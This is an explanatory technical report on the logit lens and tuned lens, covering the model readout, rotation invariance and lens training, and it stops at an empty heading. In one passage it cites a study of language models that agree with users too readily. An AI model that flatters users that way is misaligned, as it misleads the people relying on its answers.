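# What the logit lens and tuned lens need beyond hidden states

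## From hidden state to next word: the parts of a language model involved

The logit lens and the tuned lens are methods for looking inside a large language model while it processes text. Both convert the long lists of numbers that the model computes partway through its work into a ranked list of words, roughly those the model would predict if it stopped at that point. Researchers use them in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. Each lens also uses some of the model's own stored numbers for the conversion, so a person who receives only the intermediate lists may be unable to use either one.

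Nearly all large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. This section uses the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the" from Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a set of course notes on interpretability, in which the model predicts "trumpet".

### From the prompt to the hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the phrase "thanks for all the", whose tokens they number 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These numbers have no meaning of their own. The model uses each one to look up a row in the input embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. That row is a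 vector, an ordered list of numbers, and its length is the model's width, d.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two working parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the prompt, so that the vector at "the" can come to reflect that the sentence concerns Miles Davis. A feedforward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads a normalized copy of it, computes an output of the same length and adds that output back in, so the vector after, say, layer 40 is a running sum:

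h₄₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₄₀ + m₄₀)

Here h₀ is the row from the embedding matrix, and a and m are the outputs of attention and of the feedforward network in each layer. To represent word order, some models add a position vector to h₀, while others, such as Llama, handle position inside attention. The vector h₄₀ is a hidden state, meaning the vector that a transformer holds at one token position after a given layer. Many researchers picture the running sum as a stream that every layer reads from and adds to, so they also call a hidden state a residual-stream activation.

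Every layer adds a vector of the same length, so the hidden state after layer 10 has the same shape as the hidden state after the last layer. Any calculation designed for the last one will therefore also run on the earlier one, but the result may not mean much, because the content of the vector changes between layers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the next token in the highest ones.

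### From the last hidden state to a word

After the last layer, the model has one vector for each token position, and it uses the vector at "the" to predict the next word.

The first step is the final normalization, which brings the running sum, whether large or small, to a standard size. This step exists because most current transformers normalize only the copies of the sum that attention and the feedforward network read, so the sum itself has not been rescaled by the end of the stack. Two versions are common. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama 3 models use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned scale, without subtracting the average or adding a shift. Training sets a separate scale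 and, in LayerNorm, a separate shift for each of the d entries.

The normalized vector, z, then meets the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of z with every row, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If u(t) is the row for token t, then

logit(t) = z · u(t)

A logit is a raw score and can be any number, positive or negative. The token "trumpet" gets a high logit when z points in much the same direction as that token's row.

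Softmax, the last step, turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary:

P(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(s)), where the sum runs over every token s

Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, and "trumpet" has a logit of 4, "horn" 2 and "piano" 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Adding ten to all three logits would not change these percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. This also matters when an interface returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of these probabilities. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, expresses a token's log-probability as its logit minus a constant that all tokens share. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the constant and leaves the difference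 between the two logits (here 4 − 2 = 2 for "trumpet" and "horn"). The constant depends on every logit in the vocabulary, and a handful of top log-probabilities is not enough to recover it.

The software then picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token. The readout consists of the final normalization, the unembedding matrix and any scaling or capping of the logits that a particular model applies. Everything before the readout produces vectors, and only the readout connects those vectors to output words.

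### Activations and parameters

This report refers to two kinds of numbers, activations and parameters. Activations are the values the model computes from a particular prompt, including hidden states, logits and probabilities. Changing one word of the prompt changes the activations from that word onward. Parameters, also called weights, are learned in training, stored in a file and the same for every prompt. They include the embedding matrix, the weights in every layer, the scale in the final normalization and the unembedding matrix.

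Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters, gives a sense of the sizes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper on the model family, lists 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for the 70B version. The released model's vocabulary has 128,256 entries because it includes another 256 for special markers, such as the one that opens a text.

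| Part | Kind | Size in Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding matrix | Parameter | 128,256 × 8,192 |
| Hidden state | Activation | 8,192 numbers per token position, after each of 80 layers |
| Scale in the final normalization | Parameter | 8,192 numbers |
| Unembedding matrix (W_U) | Parameter | 128,256 × 8,192 |
| Logits | Activation | 128,256 numbers per token position |

The unembedding matrix holds about 1.05 billion numbers, or 1.5 percent of the model, and takes up 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The normalization scale is tiny. A single hidden state takes up only 16 kilobytes, but there is one for every layer and every token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million numbers. A provider would need to send the readout only once per model version, but would have to send new hidden states with every request.

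The input embedding matrix and the unembedding matrix have the same dimensions, and many models use one matrix for both. Jurafsky and Martin call this weight tying and describe it as the more common arrangement. Llama 3.3 70B keeps two separate matrices, so someone who had only its input embedding matrix would still lack the unembedding matrix.

Llama 3.3 70B is the reference for sizes here. Meta released it in December 2024, and it is no longer near the frontier. The research group Epoch AI ranks it 176th of 247 by overall capability in *Llama 3.3 70B*, an entry in its database of models.

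### Hidden states without the readout

The logit lens applies the model's own readout to the hidden state of an earlier layer, to show which words would already rank highest at that point. In the Northeastern example, the top word at successive depths is "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet". A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) summarizes that blog post as finding that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final answer from one layer to the next. The tuned lens has the same purpose but first passes the hidden state through a small trained conversion, called the translator. The software documentation *Tuned Lens* explains that this is done because the model may rotate, shift or stretch its representations between layers.

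Both methods need hidden states and at least some of the model's parameters. An activation-only interface returns hidden states but no parameters. A provider might offer one to let outside researchers study a model's internals without giving them the model itself. A researcher who sends "Miles Davis plays the" to such an interface and asks for layer 40 gets back 8,192 numbers for each token, but not the scale and matrix that would turn those numbers into "horn" or "jazz".

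A hidden state does not reveal the predicted word on its own, because its individual entries have no fixed meaning. In a model with RMSNorm, an engineer could rotate every hidden state, adjust the parameters to match, and get exactly the same logits for every prompt. The researcher's 8,192 numbers would look completely different, but the model would still predict "trumpet". The prediction depends on how the vector lines up with the rows of W_U, which cannot be determined from the vector alone. With enough further data, an outsider may be able to reconstruct part of the missing information, though this would take extra work.

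Hidden states are useful for some purposes even without the unembedding matrix, which converts them into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A researcher can measure the distance between two hidden states, or use labeled prompts to train a simple classifier that detects from the hidden states whether a prompt is about medicine, for example. Reading a hidden state in the model's vocabulary is harder without the matrix, because its rows are what link hidden states to specific tokens.

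Commercial interfaces generally return less than an activation-only interface would. According to Chlenski and colleagues, most users of the leading models get text and, at best, log-probabilities for a handful of likely tokens. The Claude and GPT-5 families returned no log-probabilities, so the Meta team had to leave them out of its comparison. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, documents an option to request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log-probabilities. The page covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI cautions that support for individual options differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In a vocabulary the size of Llama's, 20 tokens would be about one in 6,400. These log-probabilities also describe only the end of the computation, not intermediate layers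 such as layer 40.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine how much access to a model researchers need to study its mechanisms. They define a closed model strictly, as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text, and they judge such a system insufficient for mechanistic interpretability. This report uses the term somewhat more broadly, for any model whose weights are not public and which outsiders can reach only through its provider, whatever else the provider returns. A model behind an activation-only interface is closed in this broader sense, but it offers much more access than the text-only systems they describe, so their judgment does not automatically apply to it.

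Open-weight models don't have this difficulty. Michaelov and colleagues use that term only for models whose developers publish the complete weights, the tokenizer, the architecture, and enough code to compute the full probability distribution for any input. The weights include the readout, which consists of the normalization scale and the unembedding matrix. To download Llama 3.3 70B from Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page, a person has to accept a license and share contact information. The download includes both parts of the readout.

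Conclusions drawn from an open model may not carry over to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tested this by comparing the outputs of eleven models on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. They measured how strongly each model favored yes or no, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. Between open and closed models, the median squared correlation was 0.67 for the answers but only 0.40 for the shifts, so two models could agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the prompt. The gap narrowed when the comparison held the correct answer fixed, and it reversed for questions that both models got right, so some of the agreement came from both models knowing the answer. The experiment did not involve lenses, but it gives researchers some reason to want the readout of the closed model itself rather than rely too heavily on an open one.

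## The logit lens and the stored parameters it uses

The logit lens applies a model's own readout to hidden states from earlier layers. It requires no training and adds no parameters, so anyone with the hidden states and the complete readout can use it.

### The first results, on GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the post treats it as a dictionary between tokens and vectors. This dictionary can be used to interpret the vectors at the network's input and output, and nostalgebraist wanted to know whether it would also work for the ones in between.

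The test applied the logit lens to GPT-2, using text from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top-ranked tokens usually went from nonsense in some of the very early layers, to words of roughly the right part of speech or register, to better guesses. By the middle layers, the model's eventual choice often ranked near the top. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", some intermediate layers ranked "oreceptor" first, but later layers ranked "oregressive" first, which is correct. After "model with 175", where the correct word was "billion", "million" ranked first early on and a comma later replaced it.

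One of the exceptions was a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. A reader would expect the second "plasma" to be easy to predict. The model did predict it, but the word ranked quite low until the last few layers. From the start, nostalgebraist warned that hidden states probably hold information that no ranking of tokens would show.

These first plots also left out part of the readout, because they normalized each hidden state without applying LayerNorm's learned scale and shift. The words still made sense in GPT-2, but the omission may matter more in other models.

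### What the method leaves out

The hidden state is a running sum, so the last hidden state of an 80-layer model such as Llama 3.3 70B equals the one after layer 40 plus everything that the later layers add:

h₈₀ = h₄₀ + (a₄₁ + m₄₁) + (a₄₂ + m₄₂) + … + (a₈₀ + m₈₀)

The model's logits are readout(h₈₀). Nora Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the logit lens by setting all the later additions to zero, which leaves readout(h₄₀). In a model with RMSNorm and no output scaling, the score for token t is then

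LogitLens(h₄₀, t) = (g ⊙ h₄₀ / rms(h₄₀)) · u(t)

where rms(h₄₀) is the root mean square of the vector's entries, g is the learned scale, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and u(t) is the token's row in the unembedding matrix W_U.

At the last layer, no layers remain to be skipped, so the formula gives the model's real logits. At layer 40, it gives the logits that would result if the remaining 40 layers added nothing, which never happens in training. Zero may be a poor substitute for their output. If they add nearly the same vector for every prompt, the model may rely on that vector, and without it the readout gets an input unlike any it normally receives. The tuned lens's translators are meant to correct for this.

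*PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability methods for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Information the model relies on may also never reach the top of the ranking. The common description of the logit lens as showing what the model would predict if it stopped early therefore needs some care.

Published versions of the formula differ on whether they include the final normalization. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, leaves it out and gives the formula as W_U multiplied by the hidden state. Wang (2025) includes it in *LogitLens4LLMs*, a toolkit that extended the method to the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models.

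### One hidden state, several readings

For example, a model of width 2 with RMSNorm might have three tokens, whose rows in W_U are "cat" (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "the" (0.7, 0.7). If the hidden state is (3, 4), its root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). A learned scale of (1, 1) leaves this vector unchanged. Its dot products with the three rows are the logits, which are 0.85 for "cat", 1.13 for "dog" and 1.39 for "the", so "the" ranks first.

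Now suppose training had produced a scale of (2, 0.5). The vector multiplied by W_U becomes (1.70, 0.57), and "cat" ranks first. Only the two stored scale values have changed; the hidden state and the unembedding matrix are the same. In Llama 3.3 70B, the scale has 8,192 values, which would be easy to overlook because the unembedding matrix is far larger.

Changing the matrix affects the logits even more directly. If we return the scale to (1, 1) but swap the matrix rows for "cat" and "the", their logits swap too.

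| Readout applied to the state (3, 4) | cat | dog | the | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (1, 1) | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.39 | the |
| Scale (2, 0.5) | 1.70 | 0.57 | 1.58 | cat |
| Scale (1, 1), rows of "cat" and "the" exchanged | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.85 | cat |
| Original rows, no normalization | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.90 | the |

The last row of the table uses the survey's shorter formula. The words rank in the same order as in the first row because, with a scale of (1, 1), RMSNorm only divides all the logits by the same positive number. But softmax gives "the" a probability of 42 percent with normalization and 64 percent without it. A researcher who wants only a ranking can skip the division in a model like this one but still needs the learned scale.

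### Why hidden states alone cannot settle the words

The toy example changed the readout by hand, but hidden states don't determine the readout in a real model either, no matter how many prompts they come from. This is because the rotation mentioned earlier turns any model with RMSNorm into a second one with the same outputs.

The construction starts by folding the learned scales into the neighboring matrices. In the toy model with scale (2, 0.5), multiplying each row of W_U elementwise by the scale gives (2, 0) for "cat", (0, 0.5) for "dog" and (1.4, 0.35) for "the". These rows produce the same logits without a separate scale. The normalization scales before every attention and feedforward step can be folded in the same way, after which RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square.

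Let Q be any rotation of the d-dimensional space. Q is an orthogonal matrix, so it preserves lengths and dot products, and its transpose Qᵀ undoes it. The second model works as follows.

1. Its embedding matrix holds rotated rows, so it begins with Qh₀ where the first model begins with h₀. Any position vectors get the same rotation.
2. RMSNorm divides the state by its root mean square. A rotation leaves a vector's length alone, so both models divide by the same number, and the second model's normalized vector is Qn where the first model's is n.
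3. Each matrix W that reads the state becomes WQᵀ. Since WQᵀQn = Wn, the inside of the attention or feedforward step receives exactly the same numbers in both models.
4. Each matrix that writes back to the state gets a rotation at its output, as does any bias added there. The layer therefore adds a rotated version of what it added before, and the running sum after it is again Q times the original.
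5. By the last layer the normalized state is Qz, and the rows of W_U have become Qu(t). Their dot product, Qz · Qu(t), equals z · u(t), so every logit is the same.

In the toy model with the scale at (1, 1), a quarter turn takes the state (3, 4) to (−4, 3). The rows become (0, 1) for "cat", (−1, 0) for "dog" and (−0.7, 0.7) for "the", and the logits are still 0.85, 1.13 and 1.39, respectively. Someone who received (−4, 3) but used the old rows would get −1.13, 0.85 and −0.20, and would wrongly conclude that the model was about to write "dog".

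Each rotation gives one such model, and the argument applies to all prompts at once, so collecting more hidden states does not help. Rotation preserves lengths, distances and angles, but it preserves the link to particular words only if W_U rotates too.

The result comes from Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, who call it computational invariance and use it to shrink models. They rotate the hidden states so that most of the variation falls along a limited number of directions, then delete the directions that matter least. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Meta's Llama 2 70B and kept 99 percent of its performance on tasks given without examples. Models with LayerNorm need an extra step. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting the average singles out one direction in the space, so an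 arbitrary rotation would change the outcome. SliceGPT first moves the subtraction into the neighboring matrices, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. The argument then also applies to models such as GPT-2.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to make hidden states easier to store in low precision. Hidden states often have a few entries far larger than the rest, which makes low-precision storage difficult. A suitable rotation spreads those values out, which let QuaRot run Llama 2 70B with 4-bit weights and activations, again keeping 99 percent of its performance. A provider that serves a model processed this way through an activation-only interface might return rotated hidden states. The unembedding matrix from the original model file would decode them incorrectly, even though both versions of the model produce nearly the same text.

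*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a secret rotation hides a user's text from a server. The user keeps the embedding and unembedding matrices locally and sends only hidden states to the server, which runs the layers in between. The server could try to recover the text by matching each hidden state to the nearest row of a public embedding table. With GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B models fine-tuned on medical abstracts, the correct token was among the ten nearest more than 35 percent of the time without the rotation and at most 1.3 percent of the time with it.

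The server in that experiment is in much the same position as a researcher using an interface that returns only activations, except that the researcher usually knows all of the text behind the vectors. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that the protection may weaken against someone who knows some of that text. Output probabilities for the same prompts would help further, because the researcher could use them to estimate W_U by regression.

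The logit lens still works if the whole model is rotated once, as long as the readout is rotated with it. But if each layer had a different rotation, the lens would fail even with the full readout. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines such a model, which computes exactly what GPT-2 does, and suggests two reasons why ordinary training does not produce one. Each layer adds to the existing vector and so tends to keep its orientation, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, favors many small changes over a few big ones. SliceGPT does compute a separate rotation for each block, so applying the logit lens to a model compressed with it would also require those rotations.

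### The smaller parts of the readout

An interface would mainly have to supply W_U and the learned scale, which it could fold into a single matrix. Several smaller items can also spoil the result.

The most basic requirement is the table that links token numbers to text. Without it, the lens might report that token 10532 ranks first, which is useless to a person. Even with the table, the output can be hard to read. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models switch between writing systems, illustrates its logit lens results with the older Llama 2 13B because that model's vocabulary has whole tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, split those characters into bytes, so the lens returns fragments.

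For models with LayerNorm, the logit lens also needs the learned shift, which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever the hidden state. In the toy vocabulary, a shift of (1, 0) would add 1 to "cat", 0.7 to "the" and nothing to "dog". Some models add a bias to the logits after multiplying by W_U, which has a similar effect.

Other models alter the logits before softmax. The documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library lists a "soft cap" of 30 in the default settings for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The cap replaces each logit x with 30 · tanh(x/30), which keeps every logit between −30 and 30. Raw logits of 40 and 30 become about 26.1 and 22.8, so the first token goes from about 22,000 times as probable as the second to about 26 times. Cohere's Command R multiplies all its logits by 0.0625, according to the documentation for vLLM, a program for running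 language models. This reduces a gap of 16 between two tokens' logits to 1.

Neither operation changes how the tokens rank, so a researcher might not notice the omission, but it would still distort any measurement based on probabilities. Gurgurov and colleagues, for example, count a token only if it ranks first and has a probability above 0.1.

| Part left out | Order of tokens | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
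| Unembedding matrix | Not available | Not available |
| Learned scale | Can change | Change |
| LayerNorm shift, or bias on the logits | Can change | Change |
| Division by the root mean square (RMSNorm, no bias) | Same | Change |
| Scaling or capping of logits | Same | Change |
| Token table | Same, but only as token numbers | Same |

An interface would also have to document what it returns. Software can record the last hidden state before or after the final normalization, and a user who guesses wrong might normalize it twice. In the toy model with scale (2, 0.5), normalizing twice widens the lead of "cat" over "the" from 0.11 to 0.65. "Layer 7" may also refer to different vectors, because the GPT-2 post numbers its 48 layers from 0 to 47, while some other tools reserve 0 for the input embedding.

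Numerical precision matters mostly when the leading tokens have nearly equal logits. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range that differ by 0.11 could round to the same value. RMSNorm also adds a small constant before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. In Gemma 2 this constant is one millionth, too small to matter for a hidden state of ordinary size.

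The readout must also come from the same model version as the hidden states. Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed* describes the readout as a single component that turns hidden states into logits. The software can also compute a short fingerprint of the unembedding matrix to identify the model. A provider could publish this fingerprint with each release so that users could check for a mismatch.

W_U is by far the largest item, at 2.1 gigabytes in Llama 3.3 70B, but not every question requires all of it. Checking whether "trumpet" outranks "horn" at layer 40 requires only two rows, about 33 kilobytes, and the normalization scale. A full ranking or a true probability requires every row. Reading one hidden state with the full matrix takes about 1.05 billion multiplications, so reading all 80 layers takes 84 billion per token, somewhat more than the roughly 70 billion the model needs to process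 the token.

### Failures with every part present

The logit lens can give poor results even when the readout is complete. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues reported that it worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on the GPT-Neo family, BLOOM and OPT-125M, all later open models. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

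BLOOM and OPT-125M had a different problem: in more than half of their layers, the top token was often the one the model had just read, not a plausible next word. After "Miles Davis plays the", for example, the top token would be "the". GPT-2's hidden states, by contrast, had stopped resembling the input after the first layer. The same calculation can therefore pick up different kinds of information in different models, and a user may not know which kind to expect.

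The 2023 paper also measured bias, meaning a tendency to favor some tokens over others regardless of context. The researchers averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's real output, and compared the two averages using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A lens could get many individual predictions wrong and still do well on this test if its errors canceled out, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On average, then, the lens gave the tokens the model favors roughly 16 to 32 times too little probability. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of two models of very different sizes, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, was 0.0068 bits.

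Bias this large makes it risky to interpret the sequence of readings as the model gradually revising its prediction. Some of the change from layer to layer is the same on every text and reflects the lens's own error shrinking.

Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the later layers' additions to the hidden state have a nonzero average, which the lens discards. Second, representations drift across layers, so the same direction may represent one thing at layer 10 and another at layer 30. A few entries of the hidden state can also be enormous at some layers and not at others, and the readout is suited only to the pattern at the final layer.

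In 2021 nostalgebraist tried to make the method work for GPT-Neo by running each hidden state through the model's last layer before the readout. This helped only in part, and an outsider would also need that layer's parameters. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B holds about 0.85 billion parameters, so the provider would have to release nearly twice as many as for the readout alone. The layer's attention also needs the hidden states at earlier positions in the text.

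### Results on newer models

The models in the 2023 tests are now very old, but more recent work has found similar trouble in early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, examined four open models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B from 2024. They sorted each model's vocabulary by how common its tokens are in English Wikipedia. In the early layers, most of the logit lens's top tokens came from outside the thousand most common, and the researchers concluded that these readings were hard to trust. They explained that tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that thousand, so a lens that failed to decode anything would still produce one of them most of the time. In deeper layers, the readings moved closer to the model's real output.

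Other researchers avoid the early layers. Gurgurov and colleagues applied the lens only to the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse, in versions with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models to rewrite Malayalam words in five other scripts. Pieces of the word in Latin letters often appeared in these layers before the target script did.

How much an early-layer failure matters depends on what a researcher is looking for. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", the model plausibly works out "Texas" on the way. Over 25 such prompts that the model answered correctly, the logit lens, applied at the city's token, first placed the state among its top five words around layer 22, and the Jacobian lens around layer 7. A researcher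 using only the logit lens could easily miss the intermediate step.

The logit lens did much better on final answers. The same team asked Gemma to reason step by step and checked whether the answer already ranked first somewhere in the model before Gemma wrote any reasoning. On simple factual questions that Gemma answered correctly, the logit lens found the answer in 89 percent of cases and the Jacobian lens in 92 percent. A plausible wrong answer ranked first in at most 5 percent of cases.

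The rows of W_U can also be used to change a hidden state. Zahedi and colleagues added a word's row to the state at the last token, scaled to the state's length, and let the rest of the model run. From about layer 7 onward, this made the chosen word the top prediction at least 90 percent of the time, while random directions succeeded in at most 4 percent of trials. This is some evidence that the directions in W_U already have meaning in the model at layers where the logit lens produces mostly noise. One likely reason is that the added vector stays almost unchanged in the running sum until the readout.

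The most relevant results for closed models come from Anthropic, where Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). On a question that required the model to think of Mars and then of its color, the lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58 percent of the model's depth. On two other prompts, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, it gave little except noise until near the final layer. The researchers still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and report that it captures much of what the Jacobian lens shows but is less reliable in earlier layers. They had access to Sonnet 4.5's readout, but Anthropic does not publish the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on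 the same model.

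## The tuned lens: what is trained, on what data and at what cost

The tuned lens is meant to correct the logit lens's errors at earlier layers by placing a translator between the hidden state and the readout. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 paper, revised in 2025, that also measured the logit lens's bias. To use it, an outsider needs everything the logit lens requires, plus a trained translator for each layer of interest.

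### The formula

The translator for layer ℓ consists of a square matrix A_ℓ, with d rows and d columns, and a bias b_ℓ, a vector of d numbers. The lens applies them to the hidden state and passes the result to the model's own readout:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = readout(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

If A_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b_ℓ is zero, this is the logit lens. The logit lens treats everything that the later layers add as zero. Belrose and colleagues first replace that zero with a constant vector, b_ℓ, which can stand in for the average of those additions. They then add the matrix A_ℓ because the later layers also change how the model represents information. The matrix can rotate and stretch the hidden state and mix its entries.

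The toy model from the previous section shows what a translator can do. With a scale of (1, 1), the logit lens gave "the" the highest probability, 42 percent, for the hidden state (3, 4). Suppose the remaining layers turn this state into a final state of (4, 0), from which the model gives "cat" 53 percent, "the" 34 percent and "dog" 13 percent. A translator with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) and no bias rotates (3, 4) to (5, 0). The final normalization removes the difference in length between (5, 0) and (4, 0), so the lens now gives exactly the model's probabilities. A bias of (1, −4) with no rotation would also work for this prompt. But one translator has to work for every prompt, so its matrix and bias are trained to do best on average over a large sample of text.

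### What happens in a training step

The model itself does not change during training. Each step has four parts.

1. The model processes a batch of text as usual. The training program keeps the hidden states from every layer and the model's final probabilities, p.
2. For each layer, the program applies the translator and the readout to the hidden state, which gives the lens's probabilities, q.
3. It measures the gap between them with the KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over every token t in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the lens matches the model exactly.
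4. It works out how a small change to each number in the translator would affect the divergence, and adjusts those numbers to reduce it.

Every translator starts as the identity with zero bias, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. Training changes the translators only where this improves the match. In the toy example, the divergence starts at 0.30 bits, and the rotation reduces it to zero.

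The training target is the model's own prediction, not the actual next word in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the translators for extracting information beyond what the model had learned. It also requires no labeled data.

The fourth part shows why training requires the unembedding matrix, W_U. For a single token position, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the logit of token t is q(t) − p(t). Since logit(t) = z · u(t), the derivative with respect to the normalized vector z is

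∂KL/∂z = Σ (q(t) − p(t)) · u(t)

This derivative is a weighted sum of the rows of W_U. At the start of the toy example, the weights are −0.28 for "cat", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.08 for "the", and the sum is (−0.22, 0.26). Training moves z in the opposite direction, toward "cat" and away from "dog". Without the rows, the program could compute that "cat" had too little probability but not which way to move z. The program then carries the derivative back through the final normalization and stops at the translator.

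Training a tuned lens does not require backpropagation through the model's layers. *train tuned lens*, a third-party script on Hugging Face, runs the model with gradient tracking off and collects its hidden states. It then computes the target using only the final normalization and the output matrix. An interface that supplied the hidden states and these two components would therefore be enough for training, even if it could not compute gradients. The script assumes that the last hidden state has not yet gone through the final normalization.

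Using the finished lens also requires W_U. For Llama 3.3 70B, a translator maps 8,192 numbers to another 8,192, which only the readout can turn into words. A researcher could fit a translator without W_U, by plain regression onto the final hidden state, but would still need W_U to read its output.

### The text and the training time

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens for 250 steps of 2¹⁸ (262,144) tokens each. When they could, they used held-out text from the model's pretraining dataset and kept a separate part of it for evaluation. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, which had no public held-out data, they used the Pile, a large public text collection. OPT's data was not public either, but a member of Meta's OPT team helped them train a lens on it.

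Providers of closed models rarely publish their training data, so an outsider would have to train a tuned lens on other text. The choice of text may not matter much. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses for Llama models on the Pile. They report that switching to another dataset made a negligible difference in preliminary work, but they did not study this systematically.

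Training took little compute for the models of 2023. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of translators in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. A training log by one of Belrose's co-authors, *pythia-160m-deduped* (levmckinney, 2023), records a run of 3 hours and 39 minutes for a model of 160 million parameters on a single, smaller GPU. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a study of models that agree with users too readily, followed the same training recipe as Belrose and colleagues on the same kind of eight-GPU machine.

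According to Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses*, the standard software's training command downloads the model from Hugging Face and runs it locally. A researcher with access only to activations would have to replace that part with code that requests hidden states from the provider, and would still need the readout.

### Why each layer has its own translator

Hidden states change too much from layer to layer for a single translator to serve the whole model, although one would take far fewer resources. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of every pair of layers in Pythia 12B, one of a family of open research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI. A covariance matrix records how much each entry of the hidden state varies across a sample of text and which entries vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices tended to be, and the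 last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those of the layers before it. The correction an earlier layer needs depends on how much its matrix differs from the last layer's.

Some models also have outlier dimensions, a few entries of the hidden state with far more variance than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison between layers. When the researchers removed them, the remaining differences grew smoothly with depth.

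An outlier in a hidden state can distort a reading through the final normalization. Suppose a hidden state has 8,192 entries, all of size about 1 except for one of 300. That entry raises the root mean square from 1 to about 3.5, so RMSNorm shrinks the others by a factor of about 3.5. If later layers would normally cancel the outlier, the logit lens gets a badly scaled vector. A translator can reduce that entry first, but the same reduction would be wrong at a layer without the outlier.

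Translators work fairly well on neighboring layers. Belrose and colleagues applied each Pythia 12B translator to every other layer and measured how much worse its predictions became. The penalties were low overall, particularly for nearby layers, and smaller where the two layers' covariance matrices were more alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). Moving a translator from a layer with the outliers to one without them worsened predictions more than the reverse.

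### What the translators improve

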